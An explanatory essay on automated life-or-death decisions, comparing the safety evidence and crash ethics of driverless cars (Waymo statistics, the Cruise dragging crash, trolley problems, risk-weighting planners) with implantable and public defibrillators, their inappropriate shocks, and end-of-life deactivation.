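A fleet that has had fatal crashes must drive further to show that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the distance rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to about 580 million with two. Their benchmark for human drivers is also a poor match for a city taxi service, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

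Teoh and colleagues provide a better one. On non-freeway roads in the areas they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. If the crashes in San Francisco and Tempe were its only two by then (Dallas came later), it had a third of the expected number. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The calculation is rough because it applies the human rate from 2021–2024 to Waymo's later miles and doesn't adjust for neighbourhood.

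Waymo reaches a similar conclusion and publishes no separate death rate, because its cars haven't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It argues that its cars avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, drunk driving and distraction. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but confirming it requires data on actual deaths.

### How well do the figures stand up?

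Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or from studies it helped to produce. The study by Teoh and colleagues partly meets that demand. They read the reports on 736 crashes involving several operators and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

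Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The study is a preprint and relies on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. It also takes judgement to decide which crashes a reasonable person would report.

Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. But their benchmarks differ greatly, especially in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and theirs is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably because their figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo's gives most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Even with the lower benchmark, they found 76% fewer injury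 crashes in San Francisco. But the reduction there was only 35% for crashes of all severities, so a single percentage for the city is unclear without its benchmark and the type of crash.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is sceptical of the study and points out that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Others object that driverless cars have covered only a few hundred million miles, while Americans drive trillions each year. Waymo replies that the precision of such a comparison depends mainly on the smaller group, so once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding billions more hardly narrows the uncertainty. Waymo is right, and 182 injury crashes are enough to establish a reduction of around 80%. But its argument doesn't support claims about deaths, because the smaller group has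 only two or three fatal events.

Empty cars are a bigger problem. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but nobody was in 31 of the 64 Waymos that Teoh and colleagues counted. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars injure someone. Waymo answers that its airbags go off even when the car is empty, and that crashes with airbag deployments have also fallen by 82%. Empty seats can't explain the drop in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists either. So the injury figures somewhat overstate how safe the driving is, but empty cars don't explain why Waymos crash less.

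An empty taxi also adds traffic. Waymo says that overall traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its service led to more crashes, but this depends on what the taxi replaces. If the taxi replaces a human-driven car, it could drive more than five miles for each mile the car would have driven before injury crashes increased. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken the train, every mile the taxi drives adds some risk.

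The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said that "on a limited scale" the cars are safer than such drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Teoh and colleagues write that crashing less often than humans doesn't by itself make a car "safe". Waymo says that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

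Waymo can at least rule out the explanation that its cars do well because they are new. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than the latest human-driven models.

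None of this evidence covers snow, and very little of it covers fast roads. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human-driver crashes. The researchers didn't have mileage for each speed limit, so they couldn't work out how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower streets. The results are useful for judging a service like the present one in a city like Phoenix, but much less useful for judging how driverless cars would perform on a motorway in winter.

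### Other operators

US operators have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought someone might have reported to the police, 89 involved Waymo, 50 involved Cruise (a General Motors subsidiary), and 10 involved Zoox. These counts include cars with a human supervisor. They don't show which company drove more safely, because a company with few crashes may have driven few miles.

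California collected some mileage data from early driverless services in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used that data and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo. But Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles at the time, and Cruise about 750,000.

Jang tried to work around the missing mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than the number. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. This method can include every operator, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often overall. Waymo still accounts for between 79% and nearly 100% of the driverless crashes, depending on how Jang defines "driverless".

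A further weakness in all these data is that the operators write the reports. Jang used a language model to sort the written descriptions and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact on the vehicles. The contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only seven of these from the descriptions alone.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

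On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car had a fraction of a second to respond. It braked hard but hit her as well, and stopped with her underneath. A faster reaction might have made the impact less severe.

The worst mistake came after the car had stopped, which is normally the safe condition that designers want it to reach. The car had no urgent reason to move. There were now minutes to decide what to do, rather than less than a second, which was long enough for a remote worker or a passer-by to look under the car. But the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car, and its standard response was to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious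 injuries.

It is reasonable to program a car to pull over after a scrape with another car, because this clears the road and protects the people involved. Here it was disastrous because the software did not register that a person was under the car. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers to analyse the crash concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise later changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay in place after a similar collision.

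Cruise's early reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. Discrepancies in Cruise's reporting contributed to General Motors' decision to end the project, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). Even a complete report would have added only one serious-injury crash to the federal data, and the crash rate would not have separated the first impact from the decision to drive on.

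## Does a driverless car choose whom to hit?

In Santa Monica, one child ran in front of the Waymo, and nobody disputes that braking was the right response. Philosophers and much of the public have been more interested in crashes where every manoeuvre hits someone. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gives the example of a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. A human driver would decide for himself whether to head towards the children or risk his own life by going over the cliff. In a highly automated car, a programmer or a learning system would decide for him. The Commission worries that even if the decision were morally correct, somebody else would have made it about his death.

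Such cases come from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot posed in 1967. In its best-known form, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues asked the public what driverless cars should do in such cases. Their website, which opened in June 2016, showed visitors a car that was bound to kill one of two groups. In one scenario, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

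Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six characteristics twice each: species (people or pets), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The software also varied which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each of the nine factors, averaged over the others. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

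Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old, which means that visitors saved the young about three times in four when they had to choose between the two groups. Their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were much weaker.

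The researchers then sorted 130 countries into three groups by the similarity of their answers. The Western group contained North America and many European countries, the Eastern group included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group combined Latin America with France and some territories with French ties. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one. Southern visitors also favoured women more strongly and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. In more unequal countries, visitors treated rich and poor characters less equally.

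The sample is very large but self-selected, and Awad and colleagues tell policymakers not to treat it as definitive. Visitors could also think as carefully as they wished, so their answers are evidence of the policy people want, not of what drivers do in one second. Nor do the answers show that a car could carry out such a policy, because the website told visitors exactly who was in each group and who would die. The researchers themselves call this technologically unrealistic.

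### Why real crashes look different

A real driverless car has to estimate who or what is ahead, where they will move and how badly a collision would hurt them. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises a 2016 argument by Nyholm and his colleague Smids that outcomes on the road are uncertain and that the situation changes continuously instead of presenting a sudden choice between two options. For example, a gap that is open when the car plans its path may have closed by the time it next updates the plan.

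Scenarios with failed brakes also rule out braking, the most useful option. A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts to brake hard 10 metres before a pedestrian still hits the person, but at about 24 km/h. Tyres have limited grip, so a car that swerves sharply can't brake at full strength at the same time. By the time the software could be sure that braking would fail, the car should already be braking. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, a member of the Ethics Commission also recommends braking as effectively as possible.

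Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare these dilemmas are, because drivers who die can't report one and survivors may not have realised they faced one. The researchers want society to agree on a rule anyway.

If a car is allowed to swerve into one person to save another, it may hit a cyclist because its software mistook a plastic bag for a child. If such mistakes are more common than true dilemmas, a rule that permits swerving into people could kill more of them than it saves.

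A car that always brakes in an emergency still distributes risk among people during ordinary driving. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018) describes a driverless car in the middle lane of a highway, between a large truck and a small car. It could keep to the centre of its lane, leave more room for the truck, or leave more room for the small car because its occupants are more vulnerable. Each choice is defensible, but leaving more room for the truck shifts some risk onto the people in the small car, who haven't agreed to it and probably don't know about it.

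Every planner must choose the car's position and speed throughout every journey, so it distributes risk even if its designers never thought of it that way. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* reports that the philosopher Patrick Lin considers everyday design decisions of this kind more serious than the occasional dilemma.

### A planner that distributes risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that makes explicit how a car distributes risk among road users. The software generates many possible paths for the car, calculates the risk that each path imposes on every road user, and follows the path that scores best.

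The researchers define risk as R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated harm from US crash data, with separate models for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The estimated harm depends on the masses and speeds involved, the angle of the collision and the point of impact. Mass matters because a lighter vehicle's velocity changes more in a crash. If a 1,000 kg car hits a 3,000 kg van head-on, the car's velocity changes three times as much as the van's. The models do not use age, sex or any other personal characteristic.

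The software combines the risks in a cost function:

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

The weights w determine how much each term counts.

| Term | What it measures | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| J_B (Bayes) | The average risk across all road users | Lowers total risk, whoever bears it |
| J_E (equality) | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users | Avoids loading the risk onto one person |
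| J_M (maximin) | The worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | Protects the person who could be hurt most |
| J_R (responsibility) | Part of the risk to people who created the danger | Gives somewhat less weight to their risk |

For a normal path, the planner also weighs comfort and progress towards the destination. It has a maximum acceptable risk, which it may exceed only if no permitted path exists, and in that case it considers risk alone.

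### Moving 30 centimetres

Suppose a driverless car with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist on its right while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The planning software compares the car's current path with a path 30 cm further left. The probabilities below are invented and given per million manoeuvres. Hitting the cyclist would cause them a harm of 0.5, and a head-on crash would cause a harm of 0.3 to each of the two people in the cars.

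| | Present line | 30 cm further left |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of hitting the cyclist | 40 | 20 |
| Probability of a head-on crash | 10 | 30 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 20 | 10 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 3 | 9 |
| Risk to the passenger | 3 | 9 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Average difference in risk (J_E) | 11.3 | 0.7 |

Moving left halves the cyclist's risk but triples everyone else's, and total risk rises from 26 to 28. A planner that only minimised total risk would keep the car where it was. One that gave the average and the equality term equal weight would move it, because the sum of the two terms falls from 20 to 10. The car moves as soon as the equality weight exceeds one sixteenth of the weight on average risk. The maximin term makes no difference because the worst possible harm is 0.5 on both lines, and the example assumes that nobody is to blame.

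The maximum acceptable risk could change the car's choice. A limit of 15 per million for each person would rule out the current path. A limit of 8 would rule out both paths, and the car would have to wait behind the cyclist until the road was clear, as most careful drivers probably would.

The equality term can also reward a change that helps nobody. Suppose a third path left the cyclist's risk at 20 and raised the other two people's from 3 to 20. Average risk would rise to 20 and the difference would fall to zero, so with equal weights the combined cost would be 20, the same as on the present line. The planner would rank the two paths equally, although two people would face more than six times the risk on the third path. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) mentions a published criticism that some of the planner's principles may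 directly oppose each other, as the average-risk and equality terms do in this example.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. It put about as much risk on the car as a "selfish" version that considered only the car's own risk, but significantly less on other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The difference was less clear in the simulated accidents, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents. They couldn't evaluate the responsibility term because the other road users in the simulation didn't react to the car. They leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk for society to decide.

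Tolksdorf and colleagues object that this planner assesses every risk from the car's own point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planner may have exact information about where both vehicles are going, but the other driver doesn't. Their alternative also estimates how uncertain other people are about what the car will do. In 683 simulated scenarios, a version that balanced everyone's risk put 7.5% to 8.7% more risk on the car than a selfish version did, and 8.4% to 22.3% less on others. A purely altruistic version had the highest total risk because it put so much on the car. The researchers had to assign other people's uncertainty by hand, since models of it are still at an early stage.

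### Is a programmed swerve premeditated?

Suppose a human driver and a driverless car face the same emergency, swerve the same way and kill the same cyclist. The argument for judging them differently has five steps.

1. The driver had about a second and reacted by reflex, without weighing one life against another.
2. People generally excuse harm that someone causes by reflex in an emergency they didn't create.
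3. The car swerved because of a policy set in advance, which people had months to consider.
4. People who had months can't plead that they had no time to think.
5. So the driver needs only an excuse, whereas the car's makers need a justification.

New America compares the programmed swerve to premeditated injury, even when the car has learned the behaviour. One expert interviewed for *'That's just weird'* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) also saw "intent" in a response trained beforehand.

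The first step is too simple, because people can compare alternatives very quickly without putting them into words. Drivers in the Leeds simulator, for example, escaped in different directions depending on how the oncoming car approached. But a driver who chooses a direction in a second has rarely weighed one life against another. The excuse also doesn't cover a driver who created the emergency by speeding or looking at a phone, because that driver had time to act differently before the emergency.

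"Premeditated injury" is also too strong. Someone who plans an injury usually has a victim in mind. An engineer who sets the equality weight in a planner knows that some people will face more risk as a result, but doesn't know who they are and doesn't want any of them to get hurt. A road engineer who decides where to put a crash barrier is in much the same position. Both need good reasons for how they distribute risk.

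Schäffner (2020), in *Between Real World and Thought Experiment*, compares crash algorithms with ordinary accidents in manually driven cars and with the dilemmas constructed in thought experiments. With a crash algorithm, someone can choose calmly, as in a thought experiment, but nobody knows what the outcome will be, as in a real accident.

### Who made the decision, and when?

Some philosophers hold that nobody decides anything just before a driverless car crashes, because lawmakers, managers and engineers made the decision when they settled how to program the car. This view supports the third step of the argument. It also implies that the car doesn't choose at all, so the question in this section's title is slightly wrong.

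Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 experts between March 2022 and July 2023, of whom 33 had worked directly on developing driverless cars and three on regulating them. Sixteen said that a car's fatal decisions come from outside it, and several of them named its designers as the source. One said that a human must have been in charge at some point, though not necessarily in the last milliseconds. The other 30 didn't raise the point in their open-ended interviews, so they didn't necessarily disagree.

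Even so, the designers choose only a policy, and the outcome depends on both that policy and the situation. In the cyclist example, they chose the weights and the method for estimating harm. They couldn't have chosen to put 9 units of risk on a particular oncoming driver, because that figure also depended on measurements the car made on the day.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes an experimental component that learns from human feedback how to respond to unavoidable collisions. In the general method, people first compare possible outcomes. A model then scores each outcome so that a larger gap between two scores means a greater chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. Under the standard formula, a one-point gap predicts that about 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring outcome. The driving software then learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn high scores.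 The paper tests the component on 200 collision scenarios annotated by people, under two ethical theories: utilitarianism, which here means minimising casualties, and Kantianism, which forbids using a person as a mere instrument whatever the result.

Nobody wrote down what such a system will do in the 201st scenario, though people chose the examples, decided which answers counted as right and judged when the system was ready for the road. If it has learned to swerve towards cyclists in some unusual light, nobody planned that, so the charge of premeditation fails. A better complaint is that the developers didn't look for the behaviour before release, which is closer to carelessness than to intent. If no reasonable test would have caught the behaviour, there may be a responsibility gap, where it seems unfair to blame anyone.

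After the first crash, once engineers know about the behaviour, leaving it in place becomes a decision, and they have plenty of time to make it. Cruise faced that decision after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and it changed its software.

### Is a human reflex better?

People excuse drivers because their last-second responses may be only reflexes, and some of the experts preferred the machine for the same reason. One argued that a reflex isn't a real decision and that a considered policy should do better. Those who took this view tended to have reservations. Some wanted to be able to see why the car had acted as it did, and some admitted that the technology wasn't yet good enough.

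Others objected that driverless cars would all make the same choice. One said that human drivers each decide differently and that something would be lost if every car followed a single algorithm. This is a weak defence of human judgement, since variation has no moral value in itself. Milford and colleagues point out that this variation would be hard to reproduce in a machine without relying on chance, which would raise its own ethical problems.

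The objection is stronger when it is applied to a whole fleet. One driver's bad habit affects the people that driver meets, but the same flaw in 3,000 cars puts the same kind of person at risk in every city where the cars operate. A fix can also reach the whole fleet. Another expert compared spending 40 years trying to persuade local drivers to slow down near a school with sending a software update to every car overnight.

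Several experts also wanted the car to have empathy or gut feeling. One doubted that it ever would, and said a car with a moral compass would be "just weird". The experts worked mainly in Europe and the United States, and the study can't show how common their views are, but it does show that people in the industry disagree about what they are trying to build.

### What may designers decide?

If designers have to choose a policy beforehand, someone has to say which policies are acceptable. The Ethics Commission says engineers should first try to prevent dilemmas, by designing cars to drive defensively and limiting where the cars operate. If harm is unavoidable, the car must put human life before animals and property. The Commission admits that this rule can go wrong, since hitting a road tanker to avoid a minor injury could cause an oil spill.

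The ninth rule of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. This conflicts with the strong preference for saving the young that participants showed in the Moral Machine experiment. Awad and colleagues don't claim that public preference must decide the rules, but they warn that regulators who give children no special status will have to explain that choice when a car sacrifices a child. The rule is also easier to follow than a preference for the young, because planning software that reliably tells a cyclist from a car can protect the more vulnerable of the two without knowing anyone's age.

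The same rule forbids "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save several others, yet it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The Commission reconciles these positions by considering when the choice is made. Germany's constitutional court had ruled, in a case about an aviation security law, that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The Commission member explains in the TUM interview that a hijacked aircraft has real, identifiable people on board, whereas a programmer doesn't know who the victims will be.

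The Commission compares programming that minimises casualties with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and everyone benefits from the lower risk of infection. Such programming could be acceptable on the same grounds, provided it reduces the risk to every road user equally.

That condition is hard to meet. A car programmed to hit the smaller group would favour people who usually walk with others over people who usually walk alone. Moving 30 cm away from cyclists favours those who cycle over those who only drive. Such policies may still leave everyone safer than they are among human drivers, but they don't make everyone safer by the same amount.

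The Commission also says that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't, but it refuses to require a car's user to die for others. These principles conflict on the hillside road, where the passenger has no duty to go over the cliff but the children did nothing to create the risk. The Commission's members couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them, so they recommended further study.

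## Which medical devices already act on their own within seconds?

An implantable defibrillator decides within seconds, without human approval, whether to shock a patient's heart. Surgeons at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore implanted the first one in a patient in February 1980. The closest equivalent in a car is automatic emergency braking, which also acts on its own, but unlike a driver, an unconscious patient can't override the device. Most defibrillators still follow rules that engineers wrote by hand and doctors adjust for each patient.

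### From heartbeat to shock

Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe their own company's devices in *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*. Other manufacturers' devices differ in detail but follow similar steps.

1. Measure the rate. An electrode in the right ventricle, one of the heart's two main pumping chambers, picks up each beat, and the device times the gap since the last one.
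2. Look for a run of fast beats. The device compares the latest ten gaps with a threshold, which for ventricular fibrillation is normally 200 beats per minute. An episode begins when eight of the ten are fast and continues while at least six are, so a few missed beats don't end it.
3. Wait. A timer runs for a period that the doctor has chosen. If the rhythm slows down, the timer goes back to zero.
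4. Tell rhythms apart. Hearts also race during exercise, and a disorder of the upper chambers (the atria) can drive the ventricles fast without being immediately lethal. The device therefore checks whether the rate rose gradually, whether the beats are irregular, and how closely the electrical signal resembles a stored recording of the patient's normal beat. These signs can hold back treatment, but not if the ventricles are beating faster than the atria.
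5. Charge. The device needs several seconds to build up enough energy for a shock.
6. Re-check and shock. Doctors can program the device to confirm that the dangerous rhythm is still there, or to shock regardless once it has charged.

Doctors can set another timer for step 4. If the heart is still racing when that timer runs out, the device treats the patient even though the other signs suggest a harmless rhythm. This limits how long the device can wrongly withhold treatment.

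Suppose a heart starts fibrillating at 300 beats per minute. The gaps between beats last 0.2 seconds, so eight of them take 1.6 seconds. After a 2.5-second timer and eight seconds of charging, the defibrillator delivers the shock about 12 seconds after the fibrillation starts, around the time the patient faints.

Some patients don't need the shock, because the device can end some episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast but more regular rhythm, with a burst of small pulses slightly faster than the heart's own beat. According to *A Single Shock During An Episode Of Ventricular Tachycardia*, eight pulses sent while the device charges can end about 69% of the episodes that are slow enough for this method.

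### Do implantable defibrillators save lives?

*Implantable cardioverter defibrillators*, by Ray, Goodall and colleagues, gives estimates of 180,000 to 450,000 sudden deaths a year in the United States. Researchers have tested implantable defibrillators in randomised trials with death as the outcome, but nobody has done this for driverless cars.

| Trial | Patients | Died without the device | Died with it |
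|---|---|---|---|
| AVID (1997) | 1,016 survivors of a dangerous ventricular rhythm | 36% in three years, on drugs | 25% |
| MADIT-II (2002) | 1,232 with a heart weakened by a heart attack | 20% in 20 months on average | 14% |
| SCD-HeFT (2005) | 2,521 with heart failure, a third of whom got the device | 29% in just under four years, on placebo | 22% |
| DANISH (2016) | 1,116 with heart failure not caused by coronary disease | 23% in five and a half years | 22% |

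In the MADIT-II trial, doctors had to implant about 18 defibrillators to prevent one death over 20 months. In the DANISH trial, the device cut sudden cardiac deaths from 8.2% to 4.3% of patients, but the difference in total deaths was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the deaths had causes that a shock can't treat. The benefit therefore depends on the slow decision about who should get a device. *Sudden Cardiac Death and Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* advises against implanting one in a patient who can't reasonably expect to live at least a year in acceptable condition.

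### Unnecessary shocks

A shock is "inappropriate" if the patient had no dangerous ventricular rhythm. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* reports that in MADIT-II, rhythms from the upper chambers caused more than 80% of inappropriate shocks, and patients who received such shocks had twice the risk of death. The shocks may have damaged their hearts, or sicker hearts may have set off more shocks.

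*Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a 40-year-old woman whose implanted defibrillator correctly withheld treatment for 127 seconds while her heart beat at 155 per minute. When the rate jumped above 214, the threshold for fibrillation, the device began to charge. Her heart slowed again before the shock, but the device would cancel only after five beats at a rate below 120, because her doctors had set up a monitoring-only zone from 120 to 183. Her heart rate was in that zone, so the device shocked her. She received six shocks before she came to the clinic.

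Better settings have made such errors less common. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* puts the share of patients who receive an inappropriate shock at 7% over four years with modern programming. It also proposes letting patients confirm treatment on a phone. Defibrillator vests already have buttons that a conscious wearer can press to hold off a shock. Such a check can work within seconds because the patient knows she is awake, which the device can't measure directly.

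### The trial that told doctors to wait

For decades, doctors programmed defibrillators to act quickly, assuming this was best for a rhythm that kills within minutes. The MADIT-RIT trial tested this assumption by comparing three sets of rules for when the device should treat. It followed 1,500 patients for an average of 1.4 years.

| Programming | Wait before treatment, by heart rate | Had inappropriate therapy | Died |
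|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 s from 170; 1 s from 200 | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | No treatment below 200; 2.5 s from 200 | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 60 s from 170; 12 s from 200; 2.5 s from 250 | 5% | 4.3% |

The reduction in inappropriate therapy is large and convincing. The evidence on deaths is weaker, since only 34 people died in the conventional group and 16 in the high-rate group. High-rate programming cut the risk of death by 55%, but the confidence interval runs from 15% to 76%, and the result for delayed programming narrowly missed statistical significance. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the mortality findings "hypothesis generating". Boston Scientific, which makes the devices, paid for the trial.

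Waiting helps partly because many fast rhythms stop by themselves. A short wait also adds little risk. If survival fell at the Dutch rate for cardiac arrests outside hospital, 6% per minute, ten more seconds would reduce a patient's chance of survival by about 1% in relative terms. (That rate comes from people who waited minutes for a shock, so it may not hold for the first few seconds.) In another trial, ADVANCE III, devices that waited for 30 fast beats out of 40 instead of 18 out of 24 gave fewer inappropriate shocks without causing more fainting, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*.

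Stuart, in *AHA*, reports that the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy" in an editorial on MADIT-RIT. He accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias. Some patients with such settings have since come to harm. In response, Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) revised the recommended settings in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, but they still held that trials and large registries should count for more than individual cases. They point out that patients never learn of the unnecessary treatment they avoided, whereas doctors record each failure to treat in detail. Driverless cars have the same problem, because reports cover crashes but usually omit those that were avoided.

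### Public defibrillators

The defibrillators on the walls of stations and offices solve an easier problem, because the patient has already collapsed. A bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device analyses the heart rhythm and advises whether to shock. Only 10% to 30% of people whose hearts stop outside hospital initially have a rhythm that a shock can treat, according to *Fully Convolutional Deep Neural Networks with Optimized Hyperparameters*. For the others, a shock does not help and may make the rhythm worse.

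The American Heart Association set accuracy goals for these devices in 1997. *Sensitivity*, the share of treatable rhythms for which the device advises a shock, should exceed 90% for ventricular fibrillation and 75% for rapid ventricular tachycardia. *Specificity*, the share of other rhythms for which the device advises no shock, should exceed 95% in general and 99% for normal rhythms.

*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* reports 94.9% sensitivity and at least 99.3% specificity for an automated external defibrillator (AED) in real cardiac arrests. If an AED with that accuracy analysed 1,000 patients, of whom 200 needed a shock, it would advise a shock for 190 of them and miss 10. It would also wrongly advise a shock for about 6 of the other 800, so about 97% of its shock advice would be right. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it would catch 180 and wrongly advise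 40 shocks, and only 82% of its shock advice would be right. The lower specificity has such a large effect because most of the patients don't need a shock.

A device that misses a rhythm can still catch it later, since it normally repeats the analysis after two minutes. The delay does less harm if someone keeps pressing on the patient's chest. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* cites research in which survival fell by 3% to 4% per minute with continuous compressions and by 10% to 12% without them.

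Many automated external defibrillators still require a bystander to press a button, but few bystanders can read a heart rhythm well enough to question the device's advice. They can make sure that nobody is touching the patient, since the device may be unable to detect contact.

### Why did people accept this?

An implantable defibrillator fully replaces the human decision to shock, yet it causes far less public controversy than a driverless car. The most obvious reason is lack of time. A cardiologist would have to watch the patient's heart constantly to review a shock within 12 seconds, so without the device, usually no one would make the decision for a patient at home.

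The device also has a narrow task, which is to determine whether the heart is in a rhythm that a shock can stop. Doctors largely agree on the answer when they look at the recording afterwards. The device doesn't have to recognise a child, predict where she will run or weigh her risk against a cyclist's, as a self-driving car might.

Doctors also know how often the devices fail, and the same patient bears both the risk and the benefit. She can refuse the implant, unlike a pedestrian, who has to share the road with driverless cars. People who collapse in a station haven't agreed to treatment, but about 90% of people whose hearts stop outside hospital die, so it is reasonable to assume they would accept an attempt to revive them.

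Prior consent is the weakest of these reasons. Heart failure patients often overestimate how much the device will prolong their lives, according to *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026). Patients in the study were 67 on average when they received the device, and consent given at that age may not reflect what a patient wants when she is dying six years later.

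### When the patient is dying

A patient with advanced cancer may go into ventricular fibrillation in her last hours. Her defibrillator detects it and gives a painful shock, perhaps several times. The shock is technically "appropriate", but it may only prolong her death.

Sweden requires doctors to remove implanted defibrillators after death, so researchers could read the recordings from 125 of them. Of these patients, 31% had received a shock in their last 24 hours. Gerstenfeld reports in *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?* that about half of the patients had do-not-resuscitate orders, and that half of those still had active devices an hour before death. Six patients with such orders received an average of 5.6 shocks each. A do-not-resuscitate order has no effect on the device until someone reprograms it.

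Most of the Swedish patients had survived a dangerous rhythm before they got the device, so they were more likely than others to have another. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a Dutch study in which 9% of patients received shocks in their last month. The Swedish researchers also found three deaths linked to devices that had missed fibrillation.

Switching off the shocks is quick and painless, and a pacemaker in the same device can keep working. Doctors regard this as withdrawing a treatment, and *Multidisciplinary Approach to Ventricular Arrhythmias in the CICU* stresses that it is ethically and legally distinct from euthanasia. Deciding in time is difficult. Al Jaff and colleagues studied 1,606 patients of a hospital in Leiden who died between 2006 and 2022. Overall, 42% had their shocks off when they died. That share rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022,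 but almost all of the increase came before 2015.

Some of the remaining deaths were sudden, and nobody could have prepared for them. But even without sudden deaths and deaths of unknown cause, only half of the patients had their device deactivated before they died. A third of the deactivations took place on the last day of life, although the patients and their doctors often had months to decide.

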